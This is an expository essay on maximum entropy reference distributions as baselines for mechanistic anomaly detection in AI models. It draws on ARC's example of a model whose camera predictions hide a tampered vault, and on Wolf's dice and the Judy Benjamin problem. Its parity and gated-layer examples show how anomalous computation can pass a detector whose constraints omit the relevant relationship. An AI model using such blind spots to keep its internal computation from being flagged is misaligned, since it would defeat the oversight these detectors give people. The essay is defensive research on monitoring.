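# Maximum Entropy Reference Distributions as a Baseline for Detecting Anomalous Computation in AI Models

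## The proposal: describing normal computation by maximum entropy

The principle of maximum entropy, or MaxEnt, is a rule for choosing a probability distribution when the available information fits more than one. It selects the distribution with the greatest entropy, roughly the most spread-out one, from those that agree with the known facts. The physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced the rule in 1957 as a way of doing statistical mechanics, and people have since used it in fields as different as radio astronomy and stock market analysis.

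A newer proposal is to use maximum entropy distributions as a baseline for AI models. While a neural network processes an input, it computes a long series of internal numbers, called activations. Anyone with access to the model can read them all, but to tell whether the model is working in its usual way, they also need a description of what its activations usually look like. To get one, they would collect some facts about the activations, typically averages, and adopt the maximum entropy distribution that agrees with those facts as the reference distribution. Activations that are very improbable under the reference would then count as a warning sign. No single paper sets out this proposal in full. Its parts come from statistics, the philosophy of probability and research on AI alignment.

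### Ordinary outputs, unusual reasons

The reference would be used for what alignment researchers call mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, even if the outputs look ordinary. The usual example comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works mainly on the theory of alignment. A model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour, and it predicts a picture of a diamond. The diamond may still be there, or a robber may tamper with the cameras or swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted picture is the same in every case, so checking it can't distinguish the cases. But the calculation behind it should differ, because it depends on light reflecting off a stable object in the first case and on what the robber does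 in the others.

Ordinary anomaly detection examines only the product. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, ARC researcher Mark Xu gave the example of a factory that measures every widget and doesn't sell any that lie more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. The factory can do this without defining a bad widget, as long as it assumes the average widget is good. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same approach to the reasoning inside a model.

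In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner writes that a detector has access to the model, a trusted set of inputs on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal, and new inputs that the detector must classify as normal or anomalous. The anomalies are not labelled in advance; if they were, this would be ordinary supervised learning. Jenner also concedes that the field has no generally accepted definition of an "anomalous mechanism", and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

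The aim is to detect when a model handles an input abnormally, whether or not the input itself is odd. ARC points out that a model can process a strange input in the normal way, and that an innocuous input can trigger abnormal behaviour.

False alarms are a serious problem even in the vault. Suppose the trusted set contains no robbery attempts, and then a clever defence stops a robber. The diamond is safe, but for a reason absent from the trusted set, and ARC grants that a detector may flag the defence as it would flag tampering. Xu has a partial answer. If new inputs come from the same source as a trusted set of a million, Xu expects new mechanisms to appear at a rate of around one in a million, so flagging all of them would cause few false alarms. That seems right for any single mechanism, but it's less convincing if there are a great many rare ones, since each may be missing from the trusted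 set while together they appear fairly often. The estimate also stops applying once the world changes. Xu notes that a model whose inputs have only included dates up to 2023 will eventually receive dates in 2024.

### Entropy and the exponential solution

Suppose a quantity can take several values $x$ with probabilities $p_x$. The surprise of a value is $-\ln p_x$, which is small for likely values and large for unlikely ones. Entropy is the average surprise:

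$$H(p) = -\sum_x p_x \ln p_x$$

A fair coin has entropy $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has entropy of about 0.325, and a coin with two heads has zero. The uniform distribution over $n$ values has the greatest possible entropy, $\ln n$.

Relative entropy compares two distributions:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p_x \ln \frac{p_x}{q_x}$$

The relative entropy $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average extra surprise from using $q$ to score values that follow $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If $q$ is uniform, then $D(p\,\|\,q) = \ln n - H(p)$, so maximizing entropy means choosing the distribution closest to uniform that fits the facts. If the starting distribution is not uniform, one minimizes the relative entropy to it instead.

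In MaxEnt the facts take the form of constraints. A constraint fixes the average of some function of the state, so that $\sum_x p_x f_i(x) = F_i$. Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, give the standard solution, which uses Lagrange multipliers. Attach a multiplier $\lambda_i$ to each constraint, and another, $\lambda_0$, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1:

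$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_x p_x \ln p_x + \lambda_0\Big(\sum_x p_x - 1\Big) - \sum_i \lambda_i\Big(\sum_x p_x f_i(x) - F_i\Big)$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $p_x$ is zero:

$$-\ln p_x - 1 + \lambda_0 - \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x) = 0$$

Solving for $p_x$ gives an exponential:

$$p_x = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x)\Big)$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the multipliers take the values that make the averages match the constraints. *Information and Entropy* (Caticha, 2007) shows that starting from a non-uniform $q$ only adds a factor $q_x$ in front of the exponential.

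Suppose a toy neuron's activation can only be 0, 1 or 2, and its average is 0.5. In the exponential form, each level's probability is a fixed fraction of the probability of the level below, and only a fraction of about 0.434 gives the right average. The resulting probabilities are 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, with an entropy of 0.90 nats. One of the many other distributions with the same average puts 0.75 on level 0 and 0.25 on level 2. Its entropy is only 0.56 nats, and it rules out level 1, which the average doesn't justify.

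### Mean and covariance give a Gaussian

Real activations, unlike the toy neuron's, are continuous, and the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the coordinates used to describe it. One therefore has to use relative entropy and choose a starting distribution (Jizba and Korbel, 2018, *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*). The natural choice is a flat distribution over the activations as the network computes them. This choice affects the result, because a distribution that is flat over the activations is not flat over their cubes, and starting from one that is flat over the cubes would give a different reference under the same constraints.

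Now take a vector $x$ of $n$ activations, and let the constraints fix the mean of each activation and the average product of each pair. Together these determine the mean vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The functions $f_i$ are then just $x_j$ and $x_j x_k$, so the exponent of the MaxEnt solution is a quadratic in $x$. Completing the square turns it into the familiar Gaussian, or bell curve:

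$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^n |\Sigma|}}\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\Big)$$

This Gaussian has greater entropy than any other distribution with the same mean and covariance. To see why, let $g$ be the Gaussian and $p$ any other such distribution. Since $-\ln g$ is quadratic, its average is the same under both distributions, so $H(g) - H(p) = D(p\,\|\,g)$, which is positive.

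The surprise score of an observation is minus the logarithm of its density under the reference. For the Gaussian it comes to

$$-\ln p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}d^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big((2\pi)^n|\Sigma|\big), \qquad d = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

The quantity $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean in units set by the covariance. The last term is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by surprise gives the same order as ranking them by Mahalanobis distance. A researcher who uses this distance is therefore using a MaxEnt reference, whether or not they realize it.

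Take two neurons that both average 5 on the trusted set, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Input A produces activations of 7 and 7, and input B produces 6 and 4. Neuron by neuron, A looks worse, since both its activations are two standard deviations out and B's are only one. The covariance reverses this:

| Input | Activations | $d^2$ with the correlation | Surprise score | $d^2$ without the correlation |
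|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 8 |
| B | 6, 4 | 10 | 6.3 | 2 |

These neurons normally rise and fall together, but in B they don't. If the Gaussian is accurate, about one normal input in nine lies at least as far out as A, and about one in 150 at least as far out as B. The last column shows the result when the two variances are measured but the correlation isn't. MaxEnt then treats the neurons as independent, and A becomes the suspicious input. Both references apply the MaxEnt rule correctly.

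A detector flags an input when its score passes a threshold, and detectors with different thresholds are hard to compare. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two anomalies score 10 and 4 while two normal inputs score 5 and 3, the anomaly scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

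### Fitted and derived references

The numbers in that example came from measurement, which makes it a fitted reference. Experimenters mostly build references this way, by running the model on the trusted set, recording the activations, and computing their mean and covariance. The detector in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fits a Gaussian to readings from a model's layers on easy, trusted examples, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) does much the same with the activations of each layer. Both papers use the Gaussian as a standard statistical tool and describe their methods without appealing to maximum entropy.

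A derived reference uses constraints calculated from the network's weights. Suppose a third neuron computes $z = x_1 - x_2$ from the two neurons above. Its mean must be 0, and its variance is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. For input B, $z$ is 2, which gives a squared distance of $4/0.4 = 10$. If nobody has calculated the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$, the reference needs a default value, usually zero. The variance of $z$ is then 2, and B's squared distance drops to 2, so B doesn't raise the alarm it should.

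Means and covariances alone don't generally determine the mean after a nonlinear step. For example, many networks set negative values to zero. If the input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean after this step is about 0.40. An input that is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability has the same mean and variance, but its mean after the step is 0.5. Anyone who carries only means and covariances from layer to layer therefore needs a default assumption about the distribution's shape, and MaxEnt supplies the Gaussian.

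ARC's programme is closer to the derived reference. Its researchers want to explain, in terms of the weights and the inputs, why a model behaves as it does on the trusted set. They have concentrated on the special case where propagating covariances through the model correctly predicts how much its output varies there. They justify this approach by the need for explanations, not by MaxEnt, though ARC's estimators for circuits also have to fill in unknown correlations. A derived reference is attractive because a fitted covariance records that two neurons move together on the trusted set but not why they do, and the reason is what distinguishes a real diamond from a tampered camera. However, a derived reference depends on defaults that may be wrong.

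### The case for maximum entropy, and Uffink's objection

*Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Shore and Johnson, 1978) quotes Jaynes's argument that using any distribution other than the least committal one would be an "arbitrary assumption of information which by hypothesis we do not have". In the toy neuron example, the rival distribution ruled out level 1 for no reason.

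Jaynes also supported MaxEnt with a counting argument. Suppose 100 readings of the toy neuron average 0.5. They might consist of 62 zeros, 26 ones and 12 twos, which is close to the MaxEnt answer, or of 75 zeros and 25 twos. There are about 60 trillion times as many ways to arrange the first set of readings as the second. This is strong support for the MaxEnt answer if all arrangements are equally likely to begin with. Caticha finds the argument compelling where it is natural to think of many repeated trials, but much less so for singular events. A further worry for activations is that training shapes them, so it's hard to see why every arrangement should start out equally likely.

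Shore and Johnson wanted a proof that didn't depend on any interpretation of entropy. They drew four axioms from the single requirement that if a problem can be solved in more than one way, the results should agree.

- **Uniqueness:** the method gives one answer.
- **Invariance:** the choice of coordinates makes no difference.
- **System independence:** for independent information about independent systems, it makes no difference whether one treats the systems separately or jointly.
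- **Subset independence:** for information about a subset of the possible states, it makes no difference whether one works with the conditional distribution inside the subset or with the full distribution.

They concluded that, for constraints on averages, maximizing any function other than entropy leads to inconsistency, unless the same distribution maximizes both. If the starting distribution is non-uniform, minimizing any function other than relative entropy leads to inconsistency, with the same exception.

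Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, answered that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or lean on unreasonably strong assumptions. The reasonable part of the axioms, on Uffink's analysis, also permits rules that maximize a whole family of other entropies, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. Each member of the family has an index $q$ and has the same maximum as

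$$U_q(p) = \Big(\sum_x p_x^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Ordinary entropy is the case where $q$ approaches 1. Jizba and Korbel trace the gap in Shore and Johnson's proof to the system independence axiom. The proof assumes that if the constraints contain nothing about an interaction between two systems, the joint distribution must be the product of the separate ones. The axiom as worded doesn't require that, because having no information about a correlation is different from knowing that there is none.

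The choice of entropy can change an event's surprise score even when the data stay the same. Suppose two on-off neurons are each on 70% of the time. Ordinary MaxEnt makes them independent, so both are off with probability $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. Maximizing the Rényi entropy with $q = 2$ keeps each neuron at 70% but lowers that probability to 0.05, which raises the surprise score for both being off from 2.4 to 3.0.

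Caticha and Giffin (2006) reply in defence of the usual entropy in *Updating Probabilities*. They accept that the independence axiom at first leaves a family of entropies, distinguished by an index, but argue that a rule meant to apply to every system must use the same index for all of them. They chose its value by appealing to the success of statistical mechanics, and Caticha later argued that only the usual value agrees with the laws of large numbers. These are decent reasons to prefer the usual entropy, but they go beyond the requirement of consistency, which was supposed to be sufficient. The dispute has continued, with *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) arguing against Rényi entropy, and Ferro and colleagues recommending alternatives to the usual entropy for strongly correlated systems.

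Neurons in a layer share their inputs, so their activations are strongly correlated. A reference fitted with a full covariance matrix partly accounts for this, because it uses measured correlations between pairs of neurons instead of assuming independence. A derived reference misses any correlations that the calculation leaves out.

### What a reference distribution has to answer for

Even if ordinary entropy is the right quantity to maximize, someone has to choose the constraints. In the two-neuron example, including or omitting one correlation changed which input looked suspicious, and MaxEnt doesn't determine whether to include it. It also isn't obvious that a measured average should become a constraint at all. *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* finds Jaynes's argument for this usual practice unsatisfactory and examines several alternatives.

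Researchers must also update the reference distribution when they enlarge the trusted set or learn that some pattern of activations never occurs in normal operation. They could recompute the MaxEnt distribution from all the constraints, minimize relative entropy from the old reference, or use conditionalization, the Bayesian rule of discarding the excluded possibilities and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Whether these methods agree has long been disputed, and the answer depends partly on how one translates data into constraints.

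A high surprise score shows that the activations are improbable under the reference, but concluding that the computation is abnormal requires a further argument. The robber's tampering and a clever new defence of the diamond might both score high. Tampering would score low if it kept the activations close to their usual mean and varying together in their usual way.

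## Wolf's dice: the answer depends on the constraints

Jaynes illustrated MaxEnt with a die. Someone throws it many times and reports only that the average was 4.5, whereas a fair die would average 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next throw.

Since the average is the only constraint, the exponential solution makes each face more likely than the one below it by a fixed factor. A factor of about 1.449 gives the right average:

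| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The probabilities rise smoothly because the constraint distinguishes the faces only by their number of spots. A die that never lands on 2 could also average 4.5, but the average alone gives no reason to suspect this. Jaynes found records of a real die, which may or may not follow the smooth distribution.

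### Wolf's 20,000 throws

Rudolf Wolf, a nineteenth-century Swiss astronomer, threw a pair of dice 20,000 times and wrote down the results. Jaynes reanalysed them in the late 1970s, and Rau, in *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell*, gives the figures for one of the two dice. Here are Wolf's counts beside the counts that three MaxEnt references predict:

| Face | Wolf's count | No constraints (fair die) | Average number of spots | Average, plus the share of 3s and 4s |
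|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | 3,333 | 3,059 | 3,287 |
| 2 | 3,449 | 3,333 | 3,164 | 3,393 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 3,333 | 3,272 | 2,823 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 3,333 | 3,384 | 2,915 |
| 5 | 3,635 | 3,333 | 3,500 | 3,731 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 3,333 | 3,621 | 3,852 |

The fair die fits Wolf's data very badly. Wolf threw about 600 more sixes than it predicts, when chance would typically move the count by about 53. An overall measure of misfit is the number of throws times the relative entropy from the observed frequencies to the reference. This is 135 for the fair die, where chance alone would give about 2.5 on average. Rau puts the probability of such a large misfit at about $10^{-56}$. *Wolf's Dice*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds Wolf's counts about $10^{50}$ times more likely under a die whose probabilities are unknown than under the fair die.

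Wolf's throws averaged 3.598. Using that average as the only constraint, as in the 4.5 problem, reduces the misfit from 135 to just 102. The predicted counts rise smoothly from face 1 to face 6, but faces 3 and 4 came up least often in Wolf's throws.

Jaynes did much better by thinking about how people make dice. The maker hollows out the spots, which removes more ivory from the six than from the one and shifts the centre of gravity. That is a physical reason to constrain the average number of spots. When the maker cuts the cube, the last dimension cut will probably differ slightly from the other two. The shortage of 3s and 4s suggested that the die was too long between those faces, so Jaynes added a constraint on how often they come up.

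With both constraints, the misfit falls to 4.7, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. The uneven cube accounts for nearly three-quarters of the original misfit, and the spots account for most of the rest. Rau puts the probability of the remaining misfit at about 2.5%, below the usual 5% limit, and suggests that the die may have had one more very small imperfection.

That last verdict is uncertain because it assumes that the frequencies have three degrees of freedom left, meaning three independent ways to depart from the reference. Jaynes first argued for five, though Jaynes (1989), in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, calls that argument "hastily concocted". With five, the probability would be about 9% and the fit would pass. Jaynes also used the data to decide which side of the cube was the odd one, which makes the test a little too generous. Neither issue affects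 the main result, because the two constraints removed about 97% of the misfit.

Every throw in Wolf's experiment was a normal throw of that die. The fair-die reference fit the data very badly because it left out two ordinary facts about the die. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) had already made the general point with two imaginary observers. Mr. A knows the averages of two quantities, while Mr. B also knows the average of a third. If that third average differs from what Mr. A would have predicted, his distribution will keep failing to match the data however long the experiment runs. Jaynes takes such a lasting failure as evidence of a missing constraint.

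Jaynes's historical example of a missing constraint comes from the work of the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs. Around 1900, Gibbs's maximum entropy distribution for a given average energy failed to predict properties such as heat capacities, and real systems always had less entropy than it implied. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, which became part of quantum theory.

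Something similar could easily happen with activations. If a reference gives high surprise scores to trusted inputs, it probably omits some fact about normal operation. Unless a researcher corrects this before scoring new inputs, the network's ordinary quirks will cause false alarms. But a good fit doesn't show that the constraints are complete. Jaynes notes that a missing constraint may leave the frequencies unchanged and affect something else, such as correlations.

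### Sample averages and exact expectations

The figure of 3.598 is the average of 20,000 throws, but the MaxEnt calculation uses it as the exact expectation of the die, which is a different quantity. Uffink objects to this substitution, the usual "constraint rule", in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*. Somebody has to convert data into constraints on a distribution, and equating averages with expectations is only one way to do it.

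The rule fails for small samples. If a single throw gives a six, the rule sets the expectation to 6, and the only distribution with that expectation makes a six certain. *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle* (2009) compares MaxEnt with three Bayesian models on fifteen problems about throws with a known average. It concludes that MaxEnt's answers are still unsatisfactory when the average comes from six throws, and more reasonable but not yet satisfactory when it comes from twelve.

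For Wolf's die the rule is harmless, since the average of 20,000 throws has a standard error of only about 0.012. Activations are harder because they need many more constraints. A Gaussian reference for 1,000 activations uses 1,000 means and 500,500 variances and covariances. If the trusted set has only 500 inputs, some combinations of activations must be constant across the sample. The rule sets their variance to exactly zero, just as a single throw of six would produce a reference in which the die always lands on six. A normal input that differs slightly in one of those combinations would then get an infinite surprise score.

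Jaynes defends MaxEnt by restricting it to "testable" information, meaning statements that can be checked against any proposed distribution, such as "the expected number of spots is 4.5". But one of his own examples is the mean of some previous measurements, which seems to assume what Uffink disputes. A fair die can easily produce two throws that average 4.5, so that average doesn't determine whether the fair die agrees with it.

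A better defence comes from Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, who concedes that sample averages are not expected values and blames the bad results on misuse of the method. If one knows that the average of some function $f$ is relevant, but not its value, MaxEnt still supplies the exponential form of the distribution. Its multiplier $\lambda$ stays unknown, and one estimates it from the data by Bayes' rule. With $n$ independent observations and a prior $p(\lambda)$, the most probable multiplier gives an expectation of

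$$\langle f\rangle = \bar f - \frac{1}{n}\frac{\partial \ln p(\lambda)}{\partial\lambda}$$

where $\bar f$ is the sample average. The correction shrinks as $n$ grows, so the constraint rule is an approximation for large samples.

*Inferring the Gibbs state of a small quantum system* (Rau, 2010) gives an example in which the correction matters. A physicist expects a source of molecules to have a temperature of about 100 kelvin, but 12,000 measurements of energy levels suggest 110. Rau's method estimates from the data that the prior expectation deserves a quarter of the weight, and arrives at 107.3. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) treats MaxEnt as a special case of Bayesian inference with a prior that favours high entropy.

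I think of Uffink's objection as having an answer, then, when somebody already knows which function is relevant.

Caticha says MaxEnt can't start without that knowledge. A list of measurements gives the average of the values, of their squares, of their cubes and of any other function, and MaxEnt doesn't determine which of these to use. Physicists often know that energy is the relevant quantity without knowing its value, whereas researchers with a large trusted set can estimate almost any average accurately but don't know which averages matter.

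### Why different distributions get the same average score

A wrong choice of constraints can hide an anomaly completely, and a short proof shows how. Let $p$ be the MaxEnt distribution for the constraints $\sum_x p_x f_i(x) = F_i$. Its exponential form gives a state $x$ the surprise score

$$-\ln p_x = \ln Z + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x)$$

Now let the states follow some other distribution $q$ that satisfies the same constraints. Their average score is

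$$\sum_x q_x(-\ln p_x) = \ln Z + \sum_i \lambda_i \sum_x q_x f_i(x) = \ln Z + \sum_i \lambda_i F_i$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $q$, so every distribution that satisfies the constraints has the same average surprise score. Since $p$ satisfies them too, that average is the entropy $H(p)$.

For example, the MaxEnt distribution for the die that averages 4.5 has an entropy of 1.61 nats. A die that lands only on 4 and 5, equally often, also averages 4.5. Under this distribution, those faces score 1.80 and 1.43, which average 1.61. A die that lands on 1 in 30% of throws and on 6 in the rest has the same mean. Its faces score 2.91 and 1.06, and their average, weighted by frequency, is again 1.61. Likewise, for a Gaussian reference over $n$ activations, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages exactly $n$ for any set of inputs with the reference's mean and covariance.

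*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) uses this result to argue for MaxEnt. It considers a game in which one player chooses a reference distribution and an opponent chooses the true distribution from those that satisfy the constraints. The first player's loss is the average surprise. If the first player chooses the MaxEnt distribution $p$, the loss is $H(p)$ whatever the opponent chooses. If the first player chooses a different reference $r$, the opponent can choose $p$, which raises the loss to $H(p) + D(p\,\|\,r)$. MaxEnt therefore gives the smallest worst-case loss.

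Grünwald and Dawid trace the result back at least to the mathematician Flemming Topsøe in 1979. Topsøe's version is about codes. The surprise of a message corresponds to the length of its codeword, and MaxEnt minimizes the worst-case average length. Grünwald and Dawid don't advocate MaxEnt on this basis, and they point out that minimax reasoning has its own problems.

This guarantee is useful for data compression, but it helps anomaly detection in one way and hurts it in another. It limits false alarms to some extent, because as long as the constraints are correct, the average score of normal inputs can't exceed $H(p)$, whatever their true distribution. But a set of anomalies with the same constrained averages gets the same average score as the normal inputs, even though the detector is meant to score anomalies higher.

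Individual scores can still differ. With an alarm threshold of 2.5, the die that lands on 1 and 6 would trigger the alarm in 30% of throws, compared with 13% for the MaxEnt die. The die that lands on 4 and 5 would never trigger it. An anomaly that preserves the averages may therefore be easier to detect than the proof suggests, or it may look more normal than normal inputs do.

### The parity example

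Sometimes the individual scores don't differ either. In the example below, three units each take the value $+1$ or $-1$. Normally the first two are independent and equally likely to take either value, and the third is their product. In the anomaly, the third is the negative of that product.

Suppose a researcher measures the mean of each unit and the average product of each pair. All six averages are zero, both normally and in the anomaly. The MaxEnt distribution with these constraints is uniform over the eight possible states. Every state therefore has probability 1/8 and a score of 3 bits, so the detector can't distinguish a normal state from a reversed one.

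Now add the average product of all three units. If the third unit always followed the rule, this would be 1, and reversed states would have probability zero. Suppose instead that the trusted set contains a few exceptions and the average is 0.98. The rule then holds 99% of the time. The four normal states share a probability of 0.99, and the four reversed states share 0.01:

| State | Example | Score with means and pairs | Score with the triple product added |
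|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $+1, -1, -1$ | 3 bits | 2.0 bits |
| Reversed | $+1, -1, +1$ | 3 bits | 8.6 bits |

The AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.995, though only the list of constraints has changed.

Continuous activations can have the same problem. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard Gaussian variables, and let $x_3 = x_1x_2$. The third activation depends entirely on the other two, yet its covariance with each of them is zero. A Gaussian reference with the correct mean and covariance scores an input by $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$, which stays the same if $x_3$ has the wrong sign. The example is realistic because many modern networks have gated layers that multiply activations together.

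### Choosing constraints without knowing the anomaly

The right constraint was easy to choose in the parity example because the anomaly was known in advance. Including every possible constraint to avoid the choice is impractical, because 1,000 units have about 166 million triple products, and even all of those can miss a relationship among four units.

Using too many constraints also does harm. Jaynes showed that a redundant constraint, one that the reference already satisfies, gets a multiplier of zero and changes nothing, but this holds for exact expectations. Sample averages contain errors, so a constraint that ought to be redundant usually alters the reference a little, and thousands of them can alter it a lot. In the extreme case, constraining the average of every possible function would concentrate the reference on the exact activations in the trusted set, and every new input would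 look infinitely surprising.

Normal data can help a researcher choose the constraints, as they did for Wolf's die. In the parity example, the uniform reference predicts that half of all trusted inputs will have reversed states. The probability of seeing twenty normal inputs in a row is then about one in a million, so a researcher could discover the missing constraint without seeing an anomaly, but only by examining all three units together. Comparing the average score on the trusted set with the entropy of the reference wouldn't help, because the two are automatically equal for a fitted reference.

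To choose among candidate sets of constraints, Rau recommends Bayesian model selection, which weighs how well each set fits the data against how many constraints it uses. Rau illustrates this with Wolf's die. The method would work well in the parity case, where adding the triple product lowers the average score of normal inputs from 3 bits to about 2.1, but someone has to propose the triple product first. The method also favours constraints that improve the description of normal activations, which needn't be the ones an anomaly violates. A relationship that matters only on rare inputs might barely improve the fit and still be the one that reveals tampering.

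Caticha mentions another criterion, which Jaynes proposed for physics. If an experiment gives the same large-scale result each time, any microscopic details that differed between the runs must be irrelevant to that result. Applied to a network, this would mean ignoring any variation in the activations that doesn't change the output. That would be a mistake in ARC's vault example, where the calculations behind a safe diamond and a tampered camera lead to the same picture, but the detector has to tell them apart. Caticha does stress that relevance depends on the question. The average energy of a gas is enough to determine its temperature, but it is almost useless for locating a particular molecule.

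Researchers can also compare sets of constraints by experiment, as they have on language models with planted misbehaviour, but a set that catches planted anomalies may miss others. They also have to choose the coordinates in which to describe the data, and this choice can make a large difference in image models.

The closest equivalent to Jaynes's knowledge of how people make dice is probably knowledge of the network's weights. Someone who worked out from them that the third unit multiplies the other two would know to constrain the triple product, whatever anomaly they were looking for. This is a good argument for a derived reference. But a large network has far more relationships between its units than a die has plausible imperfections, and a researcher who can calculate only some of those relationships still has to guess which ones an anomaly would break.

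## Judy Benjamin: learning about one region changes the probability of the region

A constraint can change probabilities that seem unrelated to it. The best-known example is about a lost soldier, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen published it in 1981 as a problem for anyone who updates by minimizing relative entropy. The same arithmetic applies when a researcher learns how a network behaves in one kind of situation but not in the others.

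### A radio message about Red territory

Judy Benjamin, the heroine of the film *Private Benjamin*, is on the Blue Army's side in a war game when her platoon gets lost. The area has a Blue half and a Red half, each divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. The soldiers landed near the centre, so Judy gives each of the four areas probability 1/4. She radios her headquarters and describes her surroundings. The duty officer can't be sure where she is, but tells her before the radio fails that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area.

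Most people say Judy should still assign probability 1/2 to being in Blue territory. Red territory then also keeps its probability of 1/2, but Judy divides it differently, giving 3/8 to Red headquarters and 1/8 to Red Second Company. Van Fraassen posed the problem to many seminar and conference audiences, and Grove and Halpern (2013) report in *Probability Update* that people overwhelmingly gave this answer.

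### The minimum relative entropy answer

Suppose Judy treats the message as a constraint and looks for the closest distribution to her old one that satisfies it. Let $r$ be the new probability of Red. The constraint forces her to give $3r/4$ to Red headquarters and $r/4$ to Red Second Company. She has no reason to distinguish the two Blue areas, so each gets $(1-r)/2$. The relative entropy to the starting distribution is then

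$$D(r) = \tfrac{3r}{4}\ln(3r) + \tfrac{r}{4}\ln r + (1-r)\ln\big(2(1-r)\big)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r} + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 - \ln 2 = 0, \qquad \frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{2}{3^{3/4}} \approx 0.877$$

The probability of Red therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.467, and the probability of Blue rises to about 0.533. Judy has become more confident that she isn't in Red territory, even though the message was only about what to expect if she is.

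It helps to separate the distance into two parts:

$$D(r) = \Big[r\ln(2r) + (1-r)\ln\big(2(1-r)\big)\Big] + r\,k$$

The bracket measures how far Red has moved from 1/2. The number $k$ is the relative entropy of the new division inside Red to the old one, about 0.131 for a change from 1:1 to 3:1. Since $k$ is multiplied by $r$, Judy can reduce the cost of the uneven division by making Red less probable. Leaving Red at 1/2 gives a total of 0.0654, while lowering it to 0.467 gives 0.0633. In general the best choice is

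$$\frac{r}{1-r} = e^{-k}$$

Since $k$ is positive whenever the division changes at all, Red always loses:

| Odds of Red headquarters, given Red | Probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.500 |
| 3:1 | 0.533 |
| 9:1 | 0.591 |
| 99:1 | 0.654 |
| Certainty | 0.667 |

Strangely, odds of 1:3 have the same effect as 3:1. If Judy knew that a message of this form was coming, and that the odds wouldn't be even, she would know that it would make Blue more probable, so she could raise her probability before hearing it. Van Fraassen suggested that the danger of the enemy's headquarters was "causing Judy Benjamin to indulge in wishful thinking". McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, bases the objection on reflection, the principle that a person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. If every possible message raises the probability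 of Blue, that average can't equal her present 1/2.

### The limiting case and the rival rules

Van Fraassen nevertheless came to think that the popular answer was mistaken. His argument, which he credited to Peter Williams, uses the last row of the table. If the officer had told Judy that she was certainly in the headquarters area if she was in Red, that would have ruled out Red Second Company. Conditionalization would then leave three equally likely areas, two of them Blue, so Blue would get 2/3. Anyone who keeps Blue at 1/2 when the odds are a million to one must either reject this result or accept that Blue jumps to 2/3 at certainty.

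Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, also examined the limiting case and concluded that Judy's probability should change, but retracted this analysis in a later paper with J. L. Ferreira.

Minimizing relative entropy avoids the jump. So do other rules, however, and van Fraassen, R. I. G. Hughes and Gilbert Harman showed in 1986 that this creates a second problem. They found two other measures of distance that seemed just as reasonable as relative entropy and gave Judy different answers. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, extend the point to an infinite class of measures and give formulas for four of them. With $p$ as the old distribution and $q$ as the new one, their formulas give these results for odds of 3:1:

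| Measure of distance | Quantity to minimize | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | $\sum (q-p)^2/p$ | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| Relative entropy | $\sum q\ln(q/p)$ | 0.467 | 0.533 |
| Hellinger | $\sum (\sqrt{q}-\sqrt{p})^2$ | 0.483 | 0.517 |
| Inverse relative entropy | $\sum p\ln(p/q)$ | 0.500 | 0.500 |

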